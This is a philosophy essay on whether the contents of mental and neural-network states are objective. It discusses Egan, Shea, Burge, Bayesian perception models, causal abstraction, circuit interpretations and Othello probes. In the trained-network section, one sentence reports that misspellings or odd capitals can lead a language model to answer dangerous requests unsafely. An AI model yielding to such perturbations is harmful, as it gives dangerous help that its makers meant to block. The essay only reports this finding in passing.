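4. A theory that aims to explain how minds represent the world should not rely on contents that its authors' interests help to choose.
5. So the content belongs to a gloss on the theory.

In support of the second step, Egan reviews the main attempts to derive content from facts that don't already involve meaning. If a state means whatever causes it, a state caused by a cat might mean the cat, but it might also mean the catlike pattern on the retina, which comes later in the same causal chain. If a state means whatever it evolved to indicate, we have to say what that is, and supporters of this approach have proposed all three answers for the frog. If a state means whatever it resembles in structure, as a map resembles a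 town, it will probably resemble many other things too.

Egan adds a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The frog's fly detector equally detects undetached fly parts, since the frog never meets one without the other. Scientists say "fly" because their language has a word for flies, which is not a fact about the frog.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A reader of Egan's précis objected that scientists' interests also decide which correlations they put in the theory, so Egan cannot confine the influence of those interests to a gloss. Egan replied that scientists do start with an ability they describe in terms of content, but that their explanation of it need not include content. This doesn't quite answer the point about correlations. A better answer is that the theory can include all three correlations, because all three are true, whereas the three contents conflict, since the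 frog's snap at the soot can't be both correct and a mistake.

### Whether unclear content is still content

Orlandi agrees with the philosopher William Ramsey that although we may be unable to say exactly what a toad's cells represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on our interests. How and where the mechanism works rules out most of the possible contents.

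Someone on Orlandi's side could add that the candidate contents sometimes give the same result. If an experimenter makes the frog's cells fire with an electrode in an empty tank, there is no fly, no food and no small dark moving thing, so the frog's state is wrong on every reading, whatever the experimenter wants to explain. Similarly, some people are definitely bald, even though people disagree about where baldness begins. This is a good reply to the claim that interests alone make a state right or wrong. It doesn't help with the soot, where a realist has to either find a further fact or accept that there is no answer.

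Ramsey also requires that a theory of representation not explain representation away, but Egan rejects this requirement. When biologists explained life by chemistry, the supposed life force dropped out of the explanation. She expects content to drop out of a successful explanation of the mind in the same way, with a gloss connecting that explanation to what we wanted to understand.

### Shea's causal test

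Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, tries to find the further fact in an animal's history. He argues that the content of the frog's state depends on why snapping became established. Snapping persisted because it brought earlier frogs food. We could also say it persisted because they snapped at small dark things, but then we would have to add that most small dark things nearby were flies. Shea chooses the condition that explains the outcome without this extra link, and so concludes that the frog's state represents a nutritious flying object.

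Egan (2020) objects in *Content is pragmatic* that this is a preference for explanations that are easier to follow. The frog exploits the correlation with small dark things just as much as the correlation with food, and both correlations are objective. She thinks a theorist who picks one because it makes the explanation clearer has let their interests influence the choice.

Shea answers that he is identifying causes, and what causes what doesn't depend on how clear an explanation is. Mass tips a scale, while volume only correlates with mass. Similarly, a frog stays alive because it eats flies, not because flies are black. He admits that it may be unclear whether the cause is a fly or a nutritious flying object.

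He also describes a rat that sets off from a certain place in a maze and finds food. A cell in its brain fires at that place, where there is also a black dot on the floor. The rat's route worked because of where the rat was, so the cell represents the place and not the dot.

Shea is right that food and darkness differ causally here, but darkness is also a cause, since it helps make the cells fire. The philosopher Karen Neander relies on causes of that kind in her account of toads. T5-2 cells in a toad's brain respond to moving wormlike shapes whether or not they are edible, and don't respond to food that looks different. She concludes that the cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus. Neander's causes explain what sets off a behavior, while Shea's explain why it persists. To prefer Shea's, we have to think that content is for explaining success. That is still a choice, though Shea makes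 it once for all animals, whereas Egan leaves it to each scientist.

In a passage that Egan quotes, Shea writes that "correct representation explains successful behavior and misrepresentation explains failure". Egan replies that the correlation between the firing of a frog's cells and the presence of a fly is enough to explain the frog's success. The frog eats because the cells fire when a fly is near and their firing sends out its tongue, and saying that the cells represent the fly adds nothing essential.

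Shea responds that we can't tell from correlations which outcomes count as successes. When a frog snaps, its tongue reliably gets wet and catches flies, but only catching flies explains why frogs still snap. Egan can include this history of catching flies as another causal fact. Shea had already suggested that anyone who accepts all these facts is arguing only about the word "representation". Egan denies this, and they still disagree about a frog that snaps at soot. Shea thinks the frog's history makes the snap a mistake, whereas Egan thinks it is a mistake only relative to what we are trying to explain.

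### Finding the vehicles

Egan is a realist about vehicles, the physical structures that carry content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that she can't be a realist about vehicles while leaving content out of the theory, because brain activity does not come already divided into vehicles. Experimenters pick something that an animal might represent, such as the start of a signal, and look for activity that varies with it. They then revise their idea of both the content and the vehicle. They may first take the vehicle to be how often one cell fires, and later decide it is the timing of the cell's pulses or a pattern across many cells. Mace and Roskies predict that Egan will have to treat vehicles as pragmatically as content, or become a realist about both.

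William Bechtel made a similar argument from research on rats. In the 1970s, researchers discovered cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. They took these "place cells" to represent places, and this idea led to the discovery of other cells that respond to the direction of the rat's head or to boundaries. Bechtel concluded that the goal of such research is to find out what cells represent. Egan replied that the real achievement was to discover which conditions make the cells fire and how their firing guides the rat.

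In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* (Brains Blog), Egan answers that the experimenters correlate activity with a variable, which is not a content. The rat's location is a fact about the rat. The relation between that location and the cell's firing belongs in the theory, but the dispute is about whether that relation fully determines a content. She accepts that a provisional content may lead scientists to a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the content belongs in the finished theory, just as a tip can lead the police to a suspect without being evidence at the trial.

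This answers the argument from discovery. The prediction that Egan's view is unstable is harder to dismiss, because how we group physical states into vehicles also depends on which ability we want to explain, as the gates with three ranges of voltage showed. If dependence on our interests is enough to put content in a gloss, vehicles seem to belong there too. Egan can reply that several groupings exist in the same tissue at once and that our interests only direct us to one of them. She can't say this about contents when one makes a snap correct and another makes the same snap a mistake. So she has a reason to treat vehicles and contents differently, but that reason is the conflict between contents, since our interests help to select both.

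### Meaning outside the laboratory

Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, shares Egan's view of how scientists use representational talk but objects to the conclusion she draws from it. The title refers to Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished the space of causes, to which scientific explanations belong, from the space of reasons, where we justify what we think and do. Egan writes in her 2025 book that if science explains our abilities, notions like content "will eventually drop out of the account". Chirimuuta replies that scientific explanations refer only to causes from the outset, so the absence of meaning from them is not a discovery and gives us no reason to doubt that people's thoughts have meaning.

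In Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says we don't have to choose between the scientific and the everyday picture of ourselves. She doubts we can always separate reasons from causes in practice. For example, when we say someone took an umbrella because she expected rain, we both explain what she did and show that it was sensible. Egan and Chirimuuta disagree mostly about people's thoughts, and Chirimuuta could accept everything Egan says about the cells in Marr's theory.

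### Peacocke on computing with contents

Peacocke proposed that some computations involve content. In such a computation, the content of a state follows from the contents of earlier states. Egan complained in 1999 that Peacocke hadn't explained what a "content-involving algorithm" is. She also said that a theory need not include content to explain a state that has it.

Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, replied that only explanations involving content can answer certain questions about how people do things. He added that only these explanations support conclusions about what people would have represented in other circumstances or have the generality of psychological explanations.

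The seeing creature from the case of the visex illustrates the claim about generality. Its eyes are 50 millimeters apart, so it finds distance by dividing 1,000 by the disparity. A similar creature with eyes 60 millimeters apart has to divide 1,200 instead. When both look at something 500 millimeters away, the first creature's disparity is 2 millimeters and the second's is 2.4. They compute different functions, but both represent the same distance, and a psychologist may well want a single explanation of how both creatures judge it.

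Egan also argues from generality, but for the opposite conclusion. She prefers to classify states without reference to their surroundings because one description then covers the same mechanism wherever it occurs, as with the visex and the audex. Her classification groups identical mechanisms that have different uses, while Peacocke's groups different mechanisms that have the same use, so generality alone doesn't favor either. Egan can also group the two seeing creatures by saying that each is in a state that normally accompanies a distance of 500 millimeters. Whether this description is as good as one that attributes content depends on what she can say when the state occurs at some other distance.

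### A disc that looks like a ball

Matthen illustrates this difficulty with a picture that looks like a photograph of a sphere but could show a flat disc lit to look exactly like a sphere. The visual system does the same thing in response to either object, so we can't tell from a description of its workings that it is right about the sphere and wrong about the disc.

Matthen looks for the difference in how people respond. They cup their hands to pick up a ball, and they expect it to roll down a slope. If children everywhere developed these responses without much experience of balls, he thinks we could conclude that people innately treat balls as spheres. The content would then have a basis in the perceiver and would help explain why people act as they do, as well as why they succeed.

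Egan replied that computational theories are supposed to explain how we come to represent things, so they should not assume that we do. She also suspected Matthen of demanding that the theory include the contents of conscious experience. Neither point directly addresses the cupped hand, but she can say that the visual state causes the hand to cup without giving that state a content.

Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, thinks the best current models of perception include content from the start. These models describe perception as updating probabilities in light of evidence. According to Rescorla, they use representational terms to describe both what they explain and what explains it.

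A simple model of the disc shows what he means. Suppose the visual system starts with a probability of 30 percent for a ball, 69.9 percent for an evenly lit disc and 0.1 percent for a disc with trick lighting. The image rules out the evenly lit disc but fits the other two equally well. By Bayes' theorem, their probabilities stay in the same ratio, 30 to 0.1, so the probability of a ball rises to about 99.7 percent. The model predicts that people will see a ball, and it explains the illusion by the low initial probability of trick lighting.

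Egan can treat the rarity of trick lighting as a fact about the environment. She can also replace "ball" and "disc" with "hypothesis 1" and "hypothesis 2" without changing the arithmetic, but then the model no longer predicts what anyone will see.

Egan's main reply to Rescorla is that models like this don't yet commit scientists to representations. They don't identify the structures that carry the probabilities or the processes that change them, and she holds that without vehicles there are no representations. She treats content as a placeholder until those details are known. She may turn out to be right, but this is a prediction about future theories. It also fits awkwardly with her account of the integrator, where she held that describing the function could explain an ability before anyone knew how the brain carried it out. If a Bayesian model can explain an illusion in the same way, at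 least one current explanation relies on content.

### Burge on accuracy

Burge's 1986 argument compared duplicates in different worlds. His later case for content depends more on what perceptual psychologists do. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that the most basic explanations in perceptual psychology use accuracy conditions to explain both why we see correctly and why we have illusions. He sees no need to translate these explanations into biology or physics, because they are already successful science.

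Burge also denies that we can replace accuracy with usefulness. He thinks the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* gives the example of an animal that often detects predators when there are none. The false alarms might make it stronger and more agile, but they would still be false. Burge thinks that a combination of facts about neurons and facts about correlations, which is close to what Egan offers, is not specific enough to explain accurate and inaccurate perception.

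Burge doesn't claim that every sense organ represents the world. Calling a thermostat accurate or inaccurate would add nothing to our explanation of it. He thinks explanations need the notion of accuracy once they involve perceptual constancies, which are abilities to perceive something as the same despite large changes in what reaches the senses. For example, a plate looks round from above and from the side, although its image on the retina changes shape. By this test, the filter in the retina may register light without representing anything. Burge could then agree with Egan about the first stage of Marr's theory and disagree with her about the surfaces that vision recovers later.

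Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, doubts that constancies show what Burge's argument requires. Marr's approach assumes that vision is for describing the world truly, so the approach's success can't establish that assumption. Engineers have also succeeded by designing vision systems for particular actions, such as a surveillance camera that follows a suspect without identifying what it is following.

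Experiments also suggest that constancy is often incomplete. In 1902, Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that they looked parallel. They set the cords to spread apart with distance, which means truly parallel cords would have seemed to converge. Springle takes such results as evidence that the constancies may not exist to represent the true properties of things, and suggests that perceptual states may have conditions of appropriateness instead of accuracy.

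### Error or an unusual cause

Everyone in this dispute can say that someone who sees the disc as a ball has made a mistake, but they disagree about what makes it a mistake.

| Position | What makes it a mistake |
|---|---|
| Egan | A gloss that we choose in order to explain how people see or grasp things |
| Shea | The past successes that established people's responses to balls |
| Matthen | An innate tendency to treat things that look like this as balls |
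| Burge and Rescorla | The content of the visual state, which is part of the scientific explanation |

If the viewer reaches for the disc, Egan can explain what happens without a notion of error. The visual state makes the hand cup, as it would to grasp a ball, but there is no ball, so the fingers meet a flat surface.

A viewer who only looks is a harder case, because no action fails. Egan can say that the viewer's visual state normally occurs when a ball is present and that no ball is present this time.

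However, the disc also sends the eye the same pattern of light that normally produces this state. The ball that is usually in the scene is missing, but the retina is receiving its usual input. We find a mismatch only if we choose the ball over the pattern of light, which is the same problem we met with the frog. A mismatch with normal conditions is therefore no more independent of our interests than content is, unless Shea or Burge is right that other facts determine the choice.

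Hillebrand's cords are a more serious problem because the illusion happens in normal conditions. When people see cords on a table as parallel, the usual cause is cords that spread apart. If we describe the visual state only by that cause, we leave out the fact that people see the cords incorrectly.

Egan can answer that the illusion is what the theory has to explain, and she allows scientists to describe what they are explaining in terms of content. If the visual system computes a function that shrinks the far end of a scene, that function explains why spreading cords look parallel, and scientists can describe the mechanism without mentioning error. But error may still belong to Marr's top level if that level includes the goal of the computation. When the goal is to find out what is where, a visual system can compute its usual function in its usual surroundings and still get the answer wrong.

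## What a trained network computes and whether descriptions of its content are objective

We need separate statements of what a system computes and what it is for, as Hillebrand's cords illustrate. Trained neural networks are good for studying the difference because researchers set up the training and can read and change every number inside the resulting network.

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer, and training adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better.

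### Three statements about one network

A network that translates French into English receives a list of code numbers, one for each word or piece of a word, and scores every code that could come next in the English version. We can say three things about this network.

| Statement | For the translation network | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal that training rewards | The best score goes to the next word of the human translation on file | The scoring rule and the training files |
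| The function that the finished weights compute | This list of codes produces those scores | Arithmetic |
| The task in terms of content | The network translates French into English | Disputed |

What training rewards, what the trained network computes, and correct translation can differ. If the training translations render "librairie" as "library" (it means a bookshop), training rewards a mistake. If those translations are right but a word is rare, the trained network may still give the wrong word the best score. Someone who knew every score the network would produce, but not that its codes stand for words, would not know that it translates.

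Training examples also don't determine what a network does with new inputs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that about 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. They also note that misspellings or odd capitals can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which its makers did not want to reward.

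Griffiths and colleagues place symbolic systems such as grammar and logic at Marr's computational level, because these characterize the problems that people and networks have to solve. The computational level then describes an ideal, and the network's processes belong to the algorithmic level. But Marr offered his formula for the retina as a specification of what the retina does. The counterpart for a network is the function its weights compute. Either usage is fine, but evidence about the problem a network has to solve isn't evidence about the function it computes. For example, a network rewarded for correct addition during training can still fail to add numbers longer than those it trained on.

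### A network that multiplies or adds

Even when we know the function from codes to scores completely, we may be able to describe it in several ways. As an illustration, imagine a network with four codes, which its screen displays as 1, 2, 4 and 3. It takes two codes and gives the best score to one. After training, it follows this table:

| × modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
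| **2** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

This is multiplication modulo 5, which means multiplying and keeping the remainder after division by 5. For example, 4 times 3 is 12, which leaves 2. Now read the symbols 1, 2, 4 and 3 as 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| + modulo 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
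| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The same network has also learned addition modulo 4. The multiplication table modulo 5 matches the addition table modulo 4 because each symbol on the screen is a power of 2 modulo 5: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2², and 3 is 2³, since 8 leaves a remainder of 3. We multiply powers of 2 by adding their exponents, and the powers repeat every four steps because 2⁴ is 16, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network could also be adding quarter turns of a dial.

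Like the gate that can be read as computing AND or OR, this network fits several descriptions, but not every description. There are 24 ways to assign 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four symbols, and only two of them produce addition modulo 4. These two differ only in which numbers they assign to the symbols 2 and 3. Some operations fit under no assignment. For example, suppose we read the symbols as the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the operation as comparing two codes digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Any code compared with itself would then give 00. But in the network's table, 1 with itself gives 1 and 2 with itself gives 4, and no relabeling can make those two results the same. So it is a fact about the network that it doesn't compute this operation, whatever anyone takes its symbols to mean.

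The training data may not be enough to determine whether the network multiplies or adds. One programmer might have produced the examples by multiplying, and another by adding quarter turns, yet the two files of codes could be identical. In that case, the history of the file might still determine which operation the network computes.

The network's mistakes also don't determine whether it is multiplying or adding, because every output that is wrong under one description is wrong under the other. If the network outputs 4 for the pair 4 and 3, it has multiplied wrongly, because the answer should be 2. Read as addition, the same output is 2 for the pair 2 and 3, which is also wrong, because the answer should be 1.

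The users could decide which table the network computes, for instance by attaching the network to a dial. Or perhaps nothing decides this, and the network computes only the pattern that the two tables share. That pattern is enough to predict the network's outputs, but not to explain how the network reaches them. One network might store all sixteen answers, while another converts its inputs to exponents and adds them. We have to look inside a network to find out which method it uses.

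### Testing a simpler model by swapping activations

The main method for this is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it takes for a system to carry out a particular computation. The researcher proposes a simpler model with a few variables and a rule for each. The researcher then pairs each variable with some of the network's activations, which are the numbers its units hold during a run. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if changes to the two always have matching effects:

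τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the simpler model, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the model. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the model. The equation requires that changing the network, running it and translating the result give the same answer as running the model with the matching change.

Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The simpler model has variables B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and an output C for whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

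Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that does this with numbers instead of pictures. It has two units for each pair. One holds the first number minus the second, and the other holds the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by 0. Both units are therefore 0 exactly when the pair matches. To test whether the first two units play the role of B₁, we copy their activations from one run into another. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

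| Run | Input pairs | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 3 and 4, 4 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| Source | 7, 7 and 1, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | No |
| Original with the first pair's units from the source | 5, 3 and 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |

The network outputs "no" in both ordinary runs but "yes" in the mixed run, as the model predicts. A correlation between the units and matching pairs would not alone show that the network uses the units this way.

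Trained networks rarely keep such variables in separate groups of units. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they couldn't find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups, but they did find them after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which means describing the same activations by different weighted sums. In the same way, we can locate a house by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and southeast. Being able to redescribe the activations makes the method useful for real networks, but raises the question of how much redescription to allow.

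### Deriving content from causal role

Geiger and colleagues also use the example to explain how a state inside a system comes to represent something. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. When a child looks at two shapes and two faces, some inner states stand for those items, and the output stands for "yes" or "no". They want to explain why a state between the input and the output would mean that the two faces have the same expression.

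Their answer uses three conditions from earlier work by Harding. The state must carry information about whether the expressions match, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent. B₂ meets all three. Its value correlates with whether the expressions match, the final answer depends on it, and if an experimenter forces it to 0 while both faces are smiling, it wrongly indicates a mismatch and leads to a wrong answer. The activations that play the role of B₂ in a network then inherit its content.

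This is a good account of how a system's internal states get their content from the content of its inputs and outputs. It doesn't explain where the content of the inputs and outputs comes from, a question Geiger and colleagues set aside. If the inputs stood for arrows, the same B₂ would mean that two arrows point in the same direction. We can infer from B₂'s causal role that it represents sameness, but whether that is sameness of expression or of direction depends on what the inputs stand for. Likewise, in the network with four symbols, a state that plays the role of an exponent would stand for a quarter turn if the symbols stood for turns.

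Errors that occur without an experimenter are harder to explain. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. We can say that it follows the simple model and has misrepresented this pair. But a slightly more complicated model that treats the pair as the network does would fit perfectly, and under that model the network has made no mistake in following its own rule. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation seems to require preferring a less accurate model. They suggest that the simple model might be more explanatory if the larger system tends to correct the error, or if simpler models predict better. A tendency to correct errors is a fact about the system, but a preference for simplicity looks more like Egan's view that our explanatory aims help decide what counts as a mistake.

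*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly objects that, under the strict definition, one model either is or is not a causal abstraction of another, even though explanations can be better or worse. A measure of partial fit would show how well the simple model matches the network, but not whether the cases it misses are errors.

### Several circuits and several interpretations

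If only one simpler model fitted each network, we could at least treat the model as a discovery about the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this was so on networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, as one of the gates in Block's adder does.

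They searched in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the job alone, and asked which logic gate each unit could be computing. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. Second, they took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searched for units that played the required roles, which they tested by swapping activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

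These numbers come partly from regrouping the several values that a unit takes across the inputs. Dividing those values at different points turns the unit into a different gate, much as moving the threshold turned Shagrir's adder into two OR gates. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't add to the numbers, because Méloux and colleagues ignored such relabelings.

The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the other search from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four functions. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in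 its last few layers alone.

Many of these explanations are compatible, although Méloux and colleagues call them incompatible because they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A network can contain two circuits that each compute its output, and a description of one is mistaken only if it claims that there is no other. The conflict is more serious when a unit computes AND under one interpretation and OR under another. Even then, the network as a whole computes XOR under every candidate interpretation.

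Later work on language models supports this distinction between different parts and different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text, added a mixed control group, and extracted three circuits for each group in each of five models, 75 in total.

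When Makou and colleagues tried each circuit on the other bands, the differences between circuits didn't matter, although the circuits looked specialized and those for rare words were larger. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance, and activations were interchangeable between common and rare words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests found two computations in those networks. The 75 circuits are therefore better evidence of how the extraction method chooses among equally good parts than of 75 ways of copying.

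Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked more closely at small groups of units in three small language models. One question about *The Lion King* requires two steps, with "Simba" as the intermediate answer and "Scar" as the final one. Yavuz ran the model on a question that required only naming Simba, then copied the activations of 12 units from that run into a run on the two-step question. In most of the question chains tested, the model then gave the intermediate answer, which never happened with 12 random units.

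Because 12 units have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. He looked for two subsets with no unit in common that could each change the preferred answer. Among the chains where the full group changed it, such a pair existed in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This measure compares the scores of the two answers, and Yavuz didn't have the models write out replies to check the separate subsets. Still, the result is a reason not to call any particular set of units the model's only representation of Simba.

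Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that units can matter to an answer without carrying its content. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, but replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The units had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so they seem to supply something the model needs in general. Nothing suggests that they represent Paris, though someone who had only set them to zero might easily have concluded that they did.

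### When any algorithm fits

So far several descriptions have fitted each network, but most conceivable ones have not. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, however, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if we may redescribe a network's activations in any way we like, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task.

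The conditions are roughly these:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

If every input produces a unique state in a layer, the proof can use a complicated enough map like a codebook. The map identifies the input from the layer's state and looks up the values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, it picks a layer state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. As with Egan's wall, whoever assigns the labels has to do the computation.

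Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real networks and measured how often a swap produced the answer the algorithm predicted. On the task with two pairs, their most complex map succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on an untrained network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a complex map, the algorithm fitted untrained models perfectly, though only the larger models learned the task when trained.

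By contrast, linear maps, such as rotations, came close to a perfect fit in a model with 410 million weights only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. The complex maps also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the maps' training data.

The result shows that whether a network fits only several descriptions or any description at all depends on which maps we allow. Untrained networks and new names give us reasons to distrust the complex maps, since a description that fits a network before it has learned anything can't explain what it learned. But linear maps may not always be right, because networks might store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues say that they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps here. They call this a dilemma, because we may miss real structure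 if we allow too few maps and will find structure everywhere if we allow too many.

In response, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm for which some map exists, because we can use each map to control the network. But they don't think every true statement of this kind explains much. In a milder case, a circuit computes whether the first pair matches and then computes the final answer directly from all four items. No part of it records whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that fact by comparing the two values the circuit does hold. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair matches too. A map can therefore turn this circuit into the model with B₁ and B₂, though few people would say that the circuit works that way.

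Geiger and colleagues argue that a good description should predict what the system does with inputs we haven't tried. If a child compares the pairs separately, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others used linear maps to find variables, then used those variables to predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Prediction is a better standard than tidiness because a description can fail it. But whether a description passes still depends on the range of new cases, and someone has to say which cases belong to the task.

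### Black and white or mine and yours

The first studies of a network trained on the game Othello are still a clear test of what a network's state represents. In Othello, players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other, and they turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. The network learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board.

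Geiger and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of such a network. Li and others classified each disc as black or white and found a non-linear representation of the board. Nanda and others classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the player about to move, and were able to read the state of the game linearly.

Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's.

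| Disc | Turn | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 | White |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | 1 | Black |

The color is the product of *m* and *t*, and no weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *k* can have the same sign as the product in all four cases. In the two cases where the disc is black, *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive, so their sum, 2*k*, must be positive. In the two cases where it is white, *a* − *b* + *k* and −*a* + *b* + *k* must both be negative, so 2*k* must also be negative, which is a contradiction. If a network stores *m* and *t*, a linear map can therefore easily recover "mine" but cannot recover "black" on its own.

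Swapping activations can distinguish the two readings without any assumption about linear maps. We can copy the state for a square with a black disc from a position where black is about to move into one where white is about to move. The network should then predict moves as though the disc were black if the state means "black", and as though it were white if the state means "mine". The readings always agree within a single position but make different predictions once the turn changes, so they are not related in the way that multiplication and addition are in the network with four symbols.

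The colors can also be relabeled, though, because the lists of moves contain only squares. If white went first and all the starting discs changed color, the legal lists would be exactly the same. Nothing in the lists or the network distinguishes black from white, except that one of them moves first. The labels "mine" and "yours" would stay the same after this swap, which is another reason to prefer them. Even these labels go beyond what the lists contain, since any other game with the same legal sequences would have produced the same network. We have to appeal to something outside the network to say that its states are about Othello discs.

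### What training and labels add

Some researchers have found that larger models are more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, and suggest that the models are approaching the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that we can't tell from this resemblance what any state represents. Two copies of the network with four symbols would have identical internal patterns, and we still couldn't tell from those patterns whether the copies multiply or turn dials. Landau and Keren add that in a follow-up study by Gröger and others, much of the reported resemblance disappeared after corrections for chance matches, which become more common in larger models.

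They trace the difficulty to the disjunction problem, which Fodor raised. If a state occurs with dogs but also with horses in poor light, correlation alone gives us no reason to say that it represents dogs and is mistaken about the horses, rather than that it represents "dog or horse in poor light".

One response is to look at how the state came to have its present use. Landau and Keren think Shea's theory suits artificial systems because it allows learning, as well as evolution, to give a state its function. The usual objection to relying on history involves Swampman, a duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would at first have no settled content, but says they could acquire it as Swampman learned from success and failure. By the same reasoning, a network whose weights came by chance from a random number generator would not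 yet represent anything, even if it matched a trained network exactly.

For a trained image classifier, this gives a reason to call its response to the horse a mistake. Training kept the weights because they gave good answers about dogs. But training compared outputs with labels, so the weights were equally successful at recognizing photographs that people label "dog". These are usually the same photographs, but if a wolf in the training set is labeled "dog", the network can match the label without finding a dog. Training history therefore rules out many contents but may leave more than one.

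Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain a network's content mainly by the labels used in training. They think it is a mistake to look for content in the network's calculations, just as it would be to look for a dollar bill's value in its molecules. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program with 10 layers of 128 units, which turns about 100,000 numbers about a loan applicant into a credit score. On their account, an output means "high risk" because training compared the program's outputs with cases that people had labeled high or low risk.

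Cappelen and Dever model this on Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, a name refers to a person because somebody once gave the person that name and others passed it on, even if a later speaker knows almost nothing about that person. They treat training as the counterpart of giving the name. On their view, a program can represent high risk even if nobody can find "high risk" anywhere in its weights.

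The details are less settled. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The program might represent the property the programmer had in mind, or the property shared by all the cases labeled high risk, which is being either high risk or one of A, B and C.

The scoring rule, such as the Brier score or log-loss, could matter too. Suppose the program gives a probability of 1 percent to an outcome that then happens. If it had given 0.1 percent instead, the penalty would have been less than 2 percent higher under the Brier score but 50 percent higher under log-loss. Training with log-loss therefore discourages extreme errors more strongly. If such errors are common with bitcoin speculators, the output might mean "high risk" under one theory of content and "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one" under another.

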